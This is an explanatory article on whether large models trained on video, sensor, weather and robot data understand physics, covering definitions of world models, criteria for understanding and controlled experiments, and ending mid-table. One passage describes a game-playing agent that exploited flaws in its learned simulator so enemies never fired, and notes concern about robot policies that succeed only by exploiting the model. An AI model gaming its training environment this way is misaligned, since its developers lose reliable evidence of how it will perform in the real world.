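# Can Large Models Learn to Understand the Physical World? Physics, 3D Scenes and Sensor Data, and How to Test It

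## The question and the models it is asked about

A large model, also called a foundation model, is a neural network trained once on a very large dataset and then used for many tasks. The best-known ones learned from text. Others now learn from records of the physical world, such as video, images of three-dimensional scenes, radar and motion-sensor readings, decades of weather measurements, and logs of what robots saw and did. Some of these models can continue a video clip from its first second, and others predict tomorrow's weather from this morning's atmospheric conditions. The predictions are often good, and the makers often take that as a sign that the model has learned how the physical world works.

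Researchers disagree about whether large models have learned to understand the physical world, because a system can predict data well without understanding what produces them. In a clip of a ball rolling off a table, the pixels come from a few facts, such as where the ball is, how fast it is moving and where the table ends. Physicists and roboticists call such facts the physical state, meaning the quantities that determine what happens next. For a ball in flight through still air, these are nearly all position and velocity. One model might infer those quantities from the pixels and use something like a law of motion to predict how they change. Another might have learned from thousands of clips of balls and tables and produce a blend of the most similar ones. On an ordinary clip, both could predict the same next second.

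Genie 3, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2025, illustrates the disagreement. It generates a scene frame by frame while a user moves around in it. Google DeepMind's product page, *Create your own worlds*, credits world models with a "deep understanding of physical environments". World Labs is a company that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded to build 3D world generators. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) puts Genie 3 and one of the company's own systems among models with "no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure". Neither statement settles much. Google's claim rests largely on how convincing the scenes are, and World Labs' claim covers only explicit understanding. Genie 3 does not build its scenes from a 3D map that an engineer could inspect, but a network can represent a layout in its internal activity without producing such a map.

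The answer matters because engineers already train and test robots and cars inside learned simulators, and a flaw in the simulated physics can become a flaw in the machine. The Chinese carmaker XPeng, for example, tests driving software in its model X-World, according to Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026). People also act on weather forecasts and need them most when the weather is unlike anything on record, which is when a model that only matches appearances would be most likely to fail.

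### How the models learn

All of these models learn by prediction. The training program hides something from the network, the network predicts it, and the program adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error. The measure of error is called the training objective. The usual objectives have no terms for mass, force or gravity, so a model learns physics only when that helps it predict.

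A video generator produces frames from a text prompt, a first image or a short clip. Most current ones work on a compressed version of the video. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes NVIDIA models in which one token, the unit the network processes, stands for a patch of 32 by 32 pixels across about four frames. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a compressed clip $x$. In one common recipe the mixture is $x_\tau = (1-\tau)x + \tau\epsilon$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the prompt, and predicts $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the clip to the noise. Training minimizes the average squared error of that prediction. To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step against the predicted direction until it reaches a clean compressed clip, which a decoder turns into frames.

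This objective weights an error roughly by how much of the picture it fills. A marble that passes through a wall breaks the laws of physics, but it fills little of the picture, so the mistake adds less to the training loss than errors in a swaying hedge that fills much of the frame.

A latent predictor predicts a compressed description of an image or video instead of producing the picture itself. The main example is Meta's V-JEPA, which follows a design that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, when he was the company's chief AI scientist. The training program cuts a video clip into blocks and hides many of them. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, and a second network uses these to predict the description of the hidden blocks. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to produce the correct description, and training reduces the distance between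 this and the prediction. The slow copy helps to prevent the encoder from giving every clip the same description, which would bring the error to zero without the encoder learning anything about the clips.

LeCun defends this design by arguing that much of the detail in a video, such as the exact flutter of leaves, is unpredictable and not worth predicting, and a description can leave it out. However, the training objective does not guarantee that the description keeps the details that matter for physics. Latent predictors also produce no frames to inspect, so researchers have to test them by other means.

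A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An image encoder turns small squares of the picture into tokens, and a language model processes them alongside the words of the question. Training raises the probability the model gives to each next token in the text. It therefore rewards getting physics right mostly where that helps predict what people have written, and captions seldom mention that a cup stays where it is when someone walks in front of it.

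Models of sensor streams learn from signals such as vibration, radio reflections or heart rhythm. One common method trains the model to fill in hidden parts of a recording. Another trains it to produce similar representations of recordings that two different sensors made at the same moment.

Weather models learn mostly from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that meteorological centres make by combining old measurements with a physics-based forecast model. The network takes the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity on a global grid at one moment and predicts the same quantities a few hours later. It then uses its own output as the next input, and repeats this to forecast days ahead. A weather model starts from numbers that are already close to the physical state, whereas a video model has to work out that state from pixels. The training data also already reflect some of the physics,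 because physical equations were used to make the reanalysis.

Robot models also handle actions. *Cosmos 3* defines an action token as the transition from the previous state of the video to the current one. If a robot's hand has pose $T_{t-1}$ (its position and orientation) at one step and $T_t$ at the next, the action is the relative movement $\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}T_t$, for instance "two centimetres forward, five degrees to the left". The same format works for cars, cameras, robot arms and human hands, with the state of the grip added as a separate number. Engineers can then use the same data to train several kinds of prediction. A forward dynamics model takes the present frame and an action and predicts what follows, while a policy takes the frame and a goal and predicts the action. Inverse dynamics means inferring an action from the frames before and after it.

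NVIDIA built Cosmos 3 to do nearly all of this in one network. It generates language by predicting the next token, and video, sound and actions by removing noise. Each method has its own set of weights, and the two sets exchange information at every layer. By 2026, then, "video generator" or "robot model" may refer to a setting of a single system, and a test result for one setting may not hold for another.

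### What "world model" has meant

World Labs traces the phrase "world model" to Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. The phrase entered neural network research in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller had an extra module, the world model, that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

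The term caught on in 2018, when David Ha, then at Google, and Schmidhuber published *World Models*, which Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits with popularising it. Their system learned a compressed version of a video game's screens and of how the screens change. An agent could then practise inside the learned game, which Ha and Schmidhuber called its dream, and use the skill in the real one. In an experiment with the shooting game Doom, the agent also found ways of moving that kept the dream's monsters from ever firing, but these did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber made the dream more random so that the agent could exploit it less. People who train robots in simulation still worry about policies that succeed only by exploiting the model.

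Zidan and colleagues write the idea as a probability, which in simplified notation is:

$$P_\theta(s', o', r \mid s, a)$$

Given the state $s$ and an action $a$, the model with weights $\theta$ predicts the next state $s'$, the next observation $o'$ (what a camera or sensor would record) and a reward $r$ (a score for how well the agent is doing). In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, many researchers still use "world model" to mean little more than this transition rule.

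Running the rule forward gives a rollout, one continuation that a model or simulator produces from a starting point. Given a photograph of a diver in mid-air, a model might produce two seconds of falling, entry and splash, and a slightly different splash on a second run. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "rollout" for these imagined sequences and "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. In the systems Oh describes, an encoder compresses the first observation, and a dynamics component predicts the next compressed state, using each prediction to make the next. A decoder can turn any of these states back into a picture. Small errors carry over from step to step, so long rollouts tend to drift.

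OpenAI stretched the term "world model" in February 2024, when it presented its video generator Sora in a report titled "Video generation models as world simulators". Sora took a prompt and returned a finished clip. No user or robot could act partway through, so the action $a$ dropped out of the formula. Zidan and colleagues note that Sora started an argument about whether such systems are world models at all.

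LeCun told a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). A system like Sora would not be a world model under that definition. Genie 3, which responds to the user's movements, would meet at least the formal part of it.

World Labs sorts the same systems by their output. It starts from a loop in which an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives an observation but never the state itself. A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for people to view, and what matters is how they look. A simulator outputs state, with geometry and physics accurate enough for a program to compute on. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs an action. Under this scheme, Sora and Genie 3 are both renderers,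 even though only Genie 3 takes actions as input. World Labs therefore divides these systems differently from LeCun, and people using different definitions can easily misunderstand each other.

World Labs also claims that rendering, simulating and planning rest on largely the same knowledge, though its scheme does not depend on this. A model that can draw a cup from any angle ought in principle to be able to simulate a push to the cup and plan how a hand would pick it up. If that is right, a good enough renderer already contains most of a simulator, and the makers of video generators have a point. But World Labs also writes in the same essay that renderers optimise for visual plausibility and that nobody should trust their output to design a building or train a robot. Only experiments can show how far the claim holds.

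### The systems of late 2026

Google announced Genie 4 in late October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, and that users can change the weather or add people by typing while the scene runs. Google also says it can simulate collisions and aerodynamics, but calls it early and experimental. Google opened it to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to software developers a day later, with worlds at 720p resolution (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*).

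Genie 4 builds on Gemini Omni, which Google revealed at its 2026 developer conference. Omni takes text, images, video and sound as input, but at launch it produced only video, according to 9to5Google. NVIDIA released Cosmos 3 in June and followed it with open models for interactive simulation on 5 November (NVIDIA, 2026). World Labs released a new model, Atlas, in September and is joining the chip maker AMD, according to the list of posts in its *Research & Insights*.

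LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris. In October 2026 the company released H-JEPA, a latent predictor that works at several levels of abstraction. Science and Technology Daily reports a large gain in planning routes through simulated mazes. Both approaches, generating the picture and predicting a description of it, have substantial funding and working systems.

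The field still has no common test for comparing world models. Science and Technology Daily points out that language models do have shared exams, and that it is harder to measure whether a model understands physics than whether its clips look right. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, surveyed 102 public benchmarks in robotics, driving and world modelling. It found that the benchmarks were fragmented and that some of the people who built a benchmark also competed on it.

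Good-looking output is weak evidence for either side, so many experiments use one of two other approaches. One is to test the model out-of-distribution, meaning on cases outside the range or kind in its training data. For example, ice is out-of-distribution for a driving model trained only on dry roads. The model has some chance of handling ice if it has learned a usable notion of friction, but if it has learned only what cars on tarmac look like, the car will probably corner as if the road were dry.

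The other approach examines the network's internal activity. Researchers fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum, to a frozen model's activity to see what information they can read from it. For example, they might run a few thousand clips of rolling balls through a video model, record the activity, fit the weights so that the sum matches each ball's true speed, and then test the probe on new clips. If it still gives the right speed, the activity contains information about speed. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the speed itself, even if the model had not. A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce the next frame.

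## What would count as understanding

Suppose two models learn to predict how long a dropped ball takes to reach the floor. Both train on the same records of drops from 1 m to 2 m, one for every 10 cm. The first model is a copier. It finds the recorded height closest to the new one and returns the time that goes with it. The second uses the law of free fall,

$$t = \sqrt{2h/g}$$

where $h$ is the height and $g$ is the strength of gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. On new heights between 1 and 2 m, the true times run from 0.45 to 0.64 s, and the copier's error is never much more than a hundredth of a second. That is less than one frame of ordinary video, so a test in this range would hardly separate the two.

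For a 4 m drop, the copier's closest record is the 2 m drop, so it gives 0.64 s, while the law gives the correct 0.90 s. For a 2 m drop on the Moon, where $g$ is about 1.62, the right answer is 1.57 s. The copier again gives 0.64 s, and so does the law if the model has 9.81 built in as a constant. To get the Moon drop right, a model has to treat gravity as a variable and have some way to find its value.

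A third model fits a straight line through the 1 m and 2 m records, $t = 0.452 + 0.187(h-1)$. Between those heights it is as accurate as the copier. At 4 m it gives 1.01 s, which is correctly longer than the 2 m time but too long. For a height of zero it gives about a quarter of a second, when the time should be zero.

Test scores are weak evidence of whether a model understands physics or has just met similar problems before. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that accuracy cannot distinguish the two, even in principle. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. A better test would depend on what people mean by understanding, and there are several serious definitions.

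### Reliable behaviour in new cases

In a 2017 book, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that fits the evidence, is consistent and is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to people who can see its typical consequences without doing the exact calculation. Someone who understands free fall knows at once that a ball falls more slowly on the Moon, and can calculate later that a 2 m drop there takes 1.57 s.

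De Regt also co-wrote *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024), which treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and proposes a way to measure it. The test would start with what-questions (what is the charge of the electron?), move on to why-questions, and end with what-if questions, such as what a weight on a spring would do if the spring broke. The what-if questions would count most, because answering them requires a good explanation and the skill to use it.

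Their main argument is that people already judge each other this way. A teacher sets an exam without inspecting the student's brain. Nobody has shown that understanding requires the mechanism humans have, so a language model could understand even if it only "guesses the next word". They also set aside the feeling of understanding, since people can have the feeling without the ability.

The standard objection to the behavioural view comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that holds a giant table of inputs and suitable replies. It would pass the exam, but few people would say that it understood anything. A defender can answer that nobody could build the table, because there are endless possible questions about heights, planets and broken springs. But a real test asks only a few hundred, and a model trained on much of the internet may have been trained on close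 relatives of most of them. The behavioural view therefore depends on choosing good questions. Chess turned out to be a poor choice. According to *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), researchers used it as a proxy for understanding for nearly 50 years before abandoning it for harder tasks.

### An internal state that mirrors the world

On another view, understanding depends on how the model gets its answers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets four conditions. The system must contain an internal model of some part of the world, and that internal model must track the property in question without memorising it. Stable rules must connect the internal model's parts to things outside, so that one number stands for height and another for speed. The system must also use the internal model to derive its predictions. Block's table fails because it has only entries,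 and its size grows with the number of cases it covers.

The best evidence that prediction can produce such a state comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Small probes could read from the network's activity whether a square was black, white or empty, with errors of about 2 per cent, while the same probes failed on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activity so that a probe would read a different board. The network's predicted moves shifted to ones that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) counts an internal feature as a representation only if it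 plays a causal role in the model's behaviour.

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that tracking states isn't enough for understanding. They borrow a thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of spring-loaded dominoes tests whether a number is prime. With 641 dominoes in the input row, one particular domino further on never falls. A model that tracked every domino could predict this and report that the domino's neighbours didn't fall either. The real explanation is that 641 is prime, which isn't the state of any domino. One could add "641 is prime" to the list of states, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that if anything can be a state, no failure could count against the view that tracking states is enough.

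The objection is fairly weak for balls and cups, because positions, speeds and contacts explain most of what happens. It matters more for weather, where a forecaster explains a storm by a pattern of pressure rather than the path of each parcel of air.

### Grasp of a compact law

Some researchers hold that to understand something is to compress it, as the free-fall law compresses any number of recorded drops into one equation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended a version of this idea for language models. He argues that to predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work out the facts, lies and motives.

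The usual way to make this precise is to count the bits needed to write the data down. A model $M$ compresses data $D$ if

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M) < L(D)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the model's description, $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of what remains to be recorded once the model has made its predictions, and $L(D)$ is the length of the raw data. The copier saves nothing, because its description grows with every record. The law costs a line plus the value of $g$, and leaves only small measurement errors to record.

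Compression can also capture the wrong thing. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary records to three laws, with a stenographer who copies the same records in shorthand. Both shorten the records, but the stenographer has only found regularities in the notation, while Kepler's laws predict where Venus will be next month. (Isaac Newton's laws also covered moons and comets, and researchers have since based a test for neural networks on that difference.) Like the stenographer, a video generator could find regularities in textures, edges and camera movement rather than the physics.

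Networks do sometimes learn the underlying law. In an effect called grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later begins to get new ones right as well. Freeborn describes a network that learned addition on a clock face this way and ended up with a compact rule based on rotations. But the training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simple solutions, and without it the network went on memorising. The task also had a simple, exact rule to find, and hours of street video may not contain one.

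People who take this view also have to explain the ballplayer who catches well but couldn't state a law of motion. Queloz and Beckmann reply that a model of how things move can be tacit. They argue that people value short, statable laws partly because they need to show others that they understand and to teach them. A network that doesn't have to do either may develop "opaque understanding", predicting well in a way nobody can read. Krenn and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, propose that a machine has understood if it can pass its understanding on to a human expert. Barman and colleagues point out that a good teacher could fail this test because of a poor student, and propose measuring how much the student's score improves. Passing would be strong evidence of understanding, but failing would be weak evidence against it for a system that produces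 only video.

### Prediction is never enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, rejects the idea that video generators learn physics. In *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, he writes that "the laws of physics are about objects, not pixels". He argues that when continuing the picture smoothly conflicts with physics, the generator keeps the picture smooth, which produces ants with four legs and people with three arms. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* that when a generated apple falls, it can be unclear whether the model has captured the scene's dynamics or simply followed a prompt that mentioned falling.

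A deeper argument applies even when a model makes no mistakes. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) recalls an old complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate results without giving them conceptual understanding. If physicists can predict very accurately and still feel that something is missing, then prediction is different from understanding. Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point with Niels Bohr's model of the atom. A student who can picture electrons jumping between orbits has still missed the point of the theory if they don't know that Bohr wanted to explain why heated gases give off light only in specific colours.

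The Othello network is the best reply to the objection that these models only learn to predict. It was also trained only to predict, yet it formed an internal representation of the board that its training objective didn't specify. A training objective determines what a network is rewarded for but leaves open how the network achieves it. Marcus's ant example is good evidence about Sora as it was then, but newer generators need their own tests. No test result can bear on the stronger claim, that no predictor could ever understand, unless the sceptic names the missing ingredient. Some sceptics say that a system must act in the world or connect its symbols to things through the senses, and researchers can test such proposals. The Bohr example shows what it takes to understand a theory, but a dog that waits at the foot of the stairs for a ball has some grasp of falling without having a theory.

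### Six criteria

These positions conflict over what understanding is, but much less over what would be evidence for it. A usable working definition is that a model understands part of the physical world to the extent that it tracks the physical state and uses it to make predictions that stay accurate when conditions change. This kind of understanding comes in degrees and applies to one subject at a time, so a model may understand falling well and friction poorly. Each criterion below rules out a way of getting right answers without this understanding.

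| What the model should do | Cheap strategy it rules out | Check with the falling ball |
|---|---|---|
| Hold beyond the training range | Copying the closest known case | A 4 m drop takes 0.90 s, not 0.64 s |
| Change its answer when the deciding variable changes, and only then | Using a cue that merely tends to go with the right answer | More height means more time; red paint makes no difference |
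| Follow the evidence when it contradicts habit | Repeating the usual outcome | After a 1 m drop that took 1.11 s, it predicts 1.57 s for 2 m |
| Get quantities right | Knowing only the direction of an effect | Four times the height takes twice the time |
| Use one state across tasks | A separate trick for each kind of question | Predicted time $t$ and landing speed $v$ fit together: $h = vt/2$ |
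| Support successful action | Producing output that only looks right | A robot hand that relies on the prediction catches the ball |

"Beyond the training range" needs a definition, because a video clip contains many thousands of numbers, and in data with that many dimensions almost every new example lies outside the region that the training examples enclose. Randall Balestriero and colleagues showed this in 2021 and concluded that practical deep learning extrapolates nearly all the time. François Chollet answered that natural data occupy a much smaller, structured part of the space, and that networks mostly fill in gaps within it. Testers can avoid the dispute by defining the range in physical terms, such as height, speed or mass. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) combines the first two criteria, requiring that a model with the true law extrapolate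 to unseen cases and ignore irrelevant details. But no law holds everywhere, and the free-fall formula is wrong for a feather in air.

Researchers usually check the second criterion with minimal pairs, two cases that differ in a single fact. The results of the language model BERT show why this check is needed. BERT came close to human scores on a test of understanding arguments, but it relied on accidental correlations in the test data that people taking the test would hardly notice. Mitchell and Krakauer call this shortcut learning.

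Zhang's own experiment bears on habit and quantity. He wrote everyday descriptions of worlds with different physics and asked three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work out the rules and predict new cases. In one world, force produces speed instead of acceleration ($F = mv$, not $F = ma$), so a pulled block reaches full speed at once and stops when the pull stops. The models passed in 6 of 15 attempts, and Gemini reverted to ordinary physics in four of its five. The total slightly understates what the models worked out, since GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time but failed three times for setting them out badly. In a harder world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second, the models failed all 15 attempts. They almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong by reverting to the standard formulas.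 Newer versions of these models exist, and the models work in text, but a video model could fail in the same way, for example by showing a ball on the Moon falling more slowly than on Earth but still too fast.

Freeborn expects the fifth criterion to cause the most trouble. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" holds that deep learning systems often capture real regularities, but as a patchwork of fragments that each work locally. Such a system could use one fragment to predict a landing time and another to predict a landing speed, and the two predictions could be inconsistent.

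Action is a demanding test of understanding because the physical outcome determines whether it succeeds. The test also doesn't depend on image quality. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) allows that a model may capture the state that matters for a decision and still render it poorly. But an action can succeed for reasons other than understanding. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Achilles, who won his fights mostly through strength, speed and reflexes. Similarly, a robot may catch well in one setting because it has quick motors and a soft grip.

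### How people would score

Most people would fail some of these tests. Many believe, as Aristotle did, that a heavier ball falls faster in proportion to its weight, so they change their answer based on a variable that hardly matters. In the early 1980s the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked university students to draw the path of a ball that shoots out of a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, though the ball goes straight. Many also thought that a ball dropped by a walking person falls straight down, when it keeps moving forward as it falls. Few people could say that a fall from four times the height takes twice as long.

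People also fail to use one state across tasks. In later experiments, students who drew the wrong path could often pick out the right one when they saw it animated. These students presumably had no trouble catching a ball. Their knowledge of motion is fragmented too, but it works well at everyday speeds and distances.

It would be odd to conclude that people understand nothing about motion, so failing one criterion doesn't show that a model understands nothing. Queloz and Beckmann suggest looking at the errors. An agent with a flawed model of a subject makes errors in a pattern that reflects the flaw, while an agent with no model makes erratic ones. The students' mistakes largely fit a pattern, roughly the belief that an object needs something to keep it moving the way it is going. A video model that made every heavy object fall too fast would have a wrong theory of falling, but it would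 be closer to understanding than one whose balls sometimes fall, sometimes hover and sometimes vanish. This doesn't justify training models to make human mistakes. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends comparing models with people on matters of judgement such as humour, but warns that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive where a correct answer exists, as it does for a falling ball.

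## Controlled experiments: models trained on simulated worlds

Several of the six criteria are easiest to check when researchers make the training data themselves. They choose a law, such as Newton's law of gravity, and write a program that simulates it to generate thousands or millions of examples. They train a network on these examples and check whether its predictions follow the law in cases held back from training. The researchers know the physical state in every example and exactly which speeds, sizes and masses the training data covered, which nobody knows for a model trained on internet video. But the simulated worlds are tiny, so a network may fail because it had too little to learn from.

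### Balls in a simulator

The usual starting point is *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, which Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance and elsewhere first posted in November 2024. They simulated three kinds of motion in two dimensions: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling along a parabola. They trained video generators with 22 to 310 million weights from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips of each motion.

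At test time a generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and produced the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program found the balls by their colour and calculated their velocities. The error was the average gap between the generated velocity $v$ and the true velocity $\hat v$, over $N$ balls and the set $T$ of usable frames:

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v_t^i-\hat v_t^i\right|$$

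Inside the training range, the results were nearly perfect. For constant motion, the 310-million-weight model trained on the most data had an error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that the measuring program makes even on flawless clips. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not close this gap. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million clips, a mid-sized model's out-of-range error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. Constant motion is about the easiest law to learn, since the ball just keeps the speed it has in the opening frames.

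How the models failed is more informative than the size of their errors. Kang and colleagues trained one model on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4.0. When they gave it slower balls, the balls sped up towards that range. When the training data also included mirror-image clips, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction just after the opening frames, presumably because a fast ball going the other way was the closest match. Kang's team calls this "case-based" generalisation, which is close to what the copier does with dropped balls.

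They also tested which features the models rely on most when matching a new case to the closest training example. One model was trained on red balls and blue squares. Given opening frames of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square immediately afterwards. The shape changed to match the colour in all 1,400 tests. In pairwise comparisons, colour had the most influence, although it has no effect on how a ball moves, followed by size, velocity and shape.

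The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues tested this with a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and knock into each other. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. After training on 6 combinations, the largest model produced clips that human judges called physically abnormal in 67 per cent of tests on unseen combinations. This fell to 18 per cent with 30 training combinations and 10 per cent with 60. A smaller model trained on the same 60 was at 24 per cent. The models could also largely fill a narrow gap in the middle of the range of training speeds, but when the gap was wide, generated balls drifted towards the fast or slow end.

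Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous images. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a single pixel, and knowing the physics does not help a model that cannot distinguish a ball that fits from one that does not.

Later work mostly agrees that models fail outside the training range. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a second evaluation, by Huberman and colleagues, with the same result. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators trained to draw objects of a given size or position extrapolated only slightly. Accuracy on positions fell from 49 per cent at 4.6 pixels outside the training range to 11 per cent at 5.8 pixels. But the claim that models copy the nearest training case may be too strong. On size, at every out-of-range radius except the smallest, the generators did better than a strategy of returning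 the nearest training value, even where they failed the test.

### Generators with earlier training

Kang's models were trained from scratch, which kept the experiment clean but made it a harsh test. A network trained only on fast balls has no data on slow ones. A person would draw on experience with other moving things, and commercial video generators have trained on much other footage.

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six such pretrained generators, including Wan, Hunyuan and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, to one simulated scene of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They froze the original weights and trained small add-on modules on 5,206 clips, using the ordinary noise-removal objective with no term for physics. Before this training, none of the six could produce a normal swing.

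Their most interesting test concerns an effect that is easy to miss. A pendulum that swings wide takes slightly longer than one that swings a little:

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the largest angle of the swing, in radians, and $T_n$ is the period of a tiny swing. The period grows by 7.1 per cent as the largest angle increases from 10° to 60°. The lamps in the training clips mostly swung through small angles, so the nonlinear part of the motion made up only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement. When given two seconds of a true swing, five of the six generators still reproduced the slowing at larger angles. Most of the slowing remained when Li and colleagues substituted an artificial swing whose period does not depend on the angle, so the generators were not just continuing the rhythm of those two seconds.

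The generators also handled lamps shorter and longer than any in training. Training lengths ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 m, and the tests included 0.70 and 1.76 m. In every case, the lamps generated by Wan, Hunyuan and another model, Helios, swung at a rate that implied a length outside the training range, on the correct side. Wan's median error in length was at most 6.3 per cent, whereas a model that copied the nearest training length would have been off by 14 to 17 per cent.

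Li and colleagues trained two models on the same clips without a pretrained generator, and this comparison matters most for Kang's result. On familiar cases, these models had about half of Wan's error. But they extrapolated in only 14 to 18 of 36 out-of-range tests of length, while Wan did so in all 36. In scenes with three lamps, they merged the lamps into one in the middle of the frame, where the lamp had been in every training clip. So earlier training on general video seems to help models extrapolate, and the failures of 2024 probably have more to do with small networks trained from scratch than with video prediction itself.

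These results are limited, partly because the out-of-range lengths were only slightly out of range. From a single frame, only Wan reproduced the slowing, and Hunyuan's lamp, released at 60°, hung motionless at an angle. Li and colleagues attribute this to missing information about the lamp's state rather than a failure to learn the law, because a single frame contains no velocity and the same model swings the lamp correctly when given two seconds of history. Their explanation is reasonable here because they tested it, but without such a test it could be used to excuse any failure. Results for impacts were worse. When a simulated block rocked and struck the floor, it lost only 31 per cent of the speed it should have lost, and still less than half when the model was given the true history.

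### Planets and forces

A model trained on video has to work out the state from pixels and also predict how it changes. Planetary orbits remove most of the first problem, because a network can receive positions directly. Kepler described the shape of orbits well enough to predict them, and Newton found the force behind them, which also explains much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits gets from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

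Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each as a sequence of positions recorded every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer (the network design behind most language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next position. The input left out the masses and velocities. On solar systems that were not in the training data, the network's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

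A network could reach that score with Newton's laws or with a good method for continuing curves. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a test called the inductive bias probe to study how the network learns something new. Suppose a learner is given the force on a planet at a few points of its orbit and has to fill in the rest. Infinitely many rules fit those points, but a learner with an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics will choose one based on masses and distances.

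1. The researchers write down the state that they think the model should track. For orbits this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They make up many small training sets in which the answer depends only on the state, with a different random rule for each set.
3. They take a fresh copy of the trained model for each set and train it a little further on that set (fine-tuning).
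4. Each copy predicts answers for the same new inputs.
5. The researchers compare these predictions in pairs, to see whether inputs with the same state get the same answer.

The copies have no single correct answer to find in the fourth step, because many rules fit a small set. So the probe measures whether the answers go by state, and accuracy doesn't come into it. When there are finitely many states and the answers are 0 or 1, the comparison gives two scores:

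$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(\hat m_D(X_i)=\hat m_D(X_j)) \,\big|\, \phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big]$$

Here $\phi(X)$ is the state that belongs to input $X$, and $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on the small set $D$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of inputs and over the small sets. R-IB is the rate at which predictions agree when the two inputs have the same state, and D-IB is the rate at which they disagree when the states differ.

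Here is an invented example. A counter starts on cell 1 of a row, and the inputs are lists of moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on cell 2, while "right, right" leaves it on cell 3. Five fine-tuned copies give these answers:

| Copy | "right" (cell 2) | "right, right, left" (cell 2) | "right, right" (cell 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
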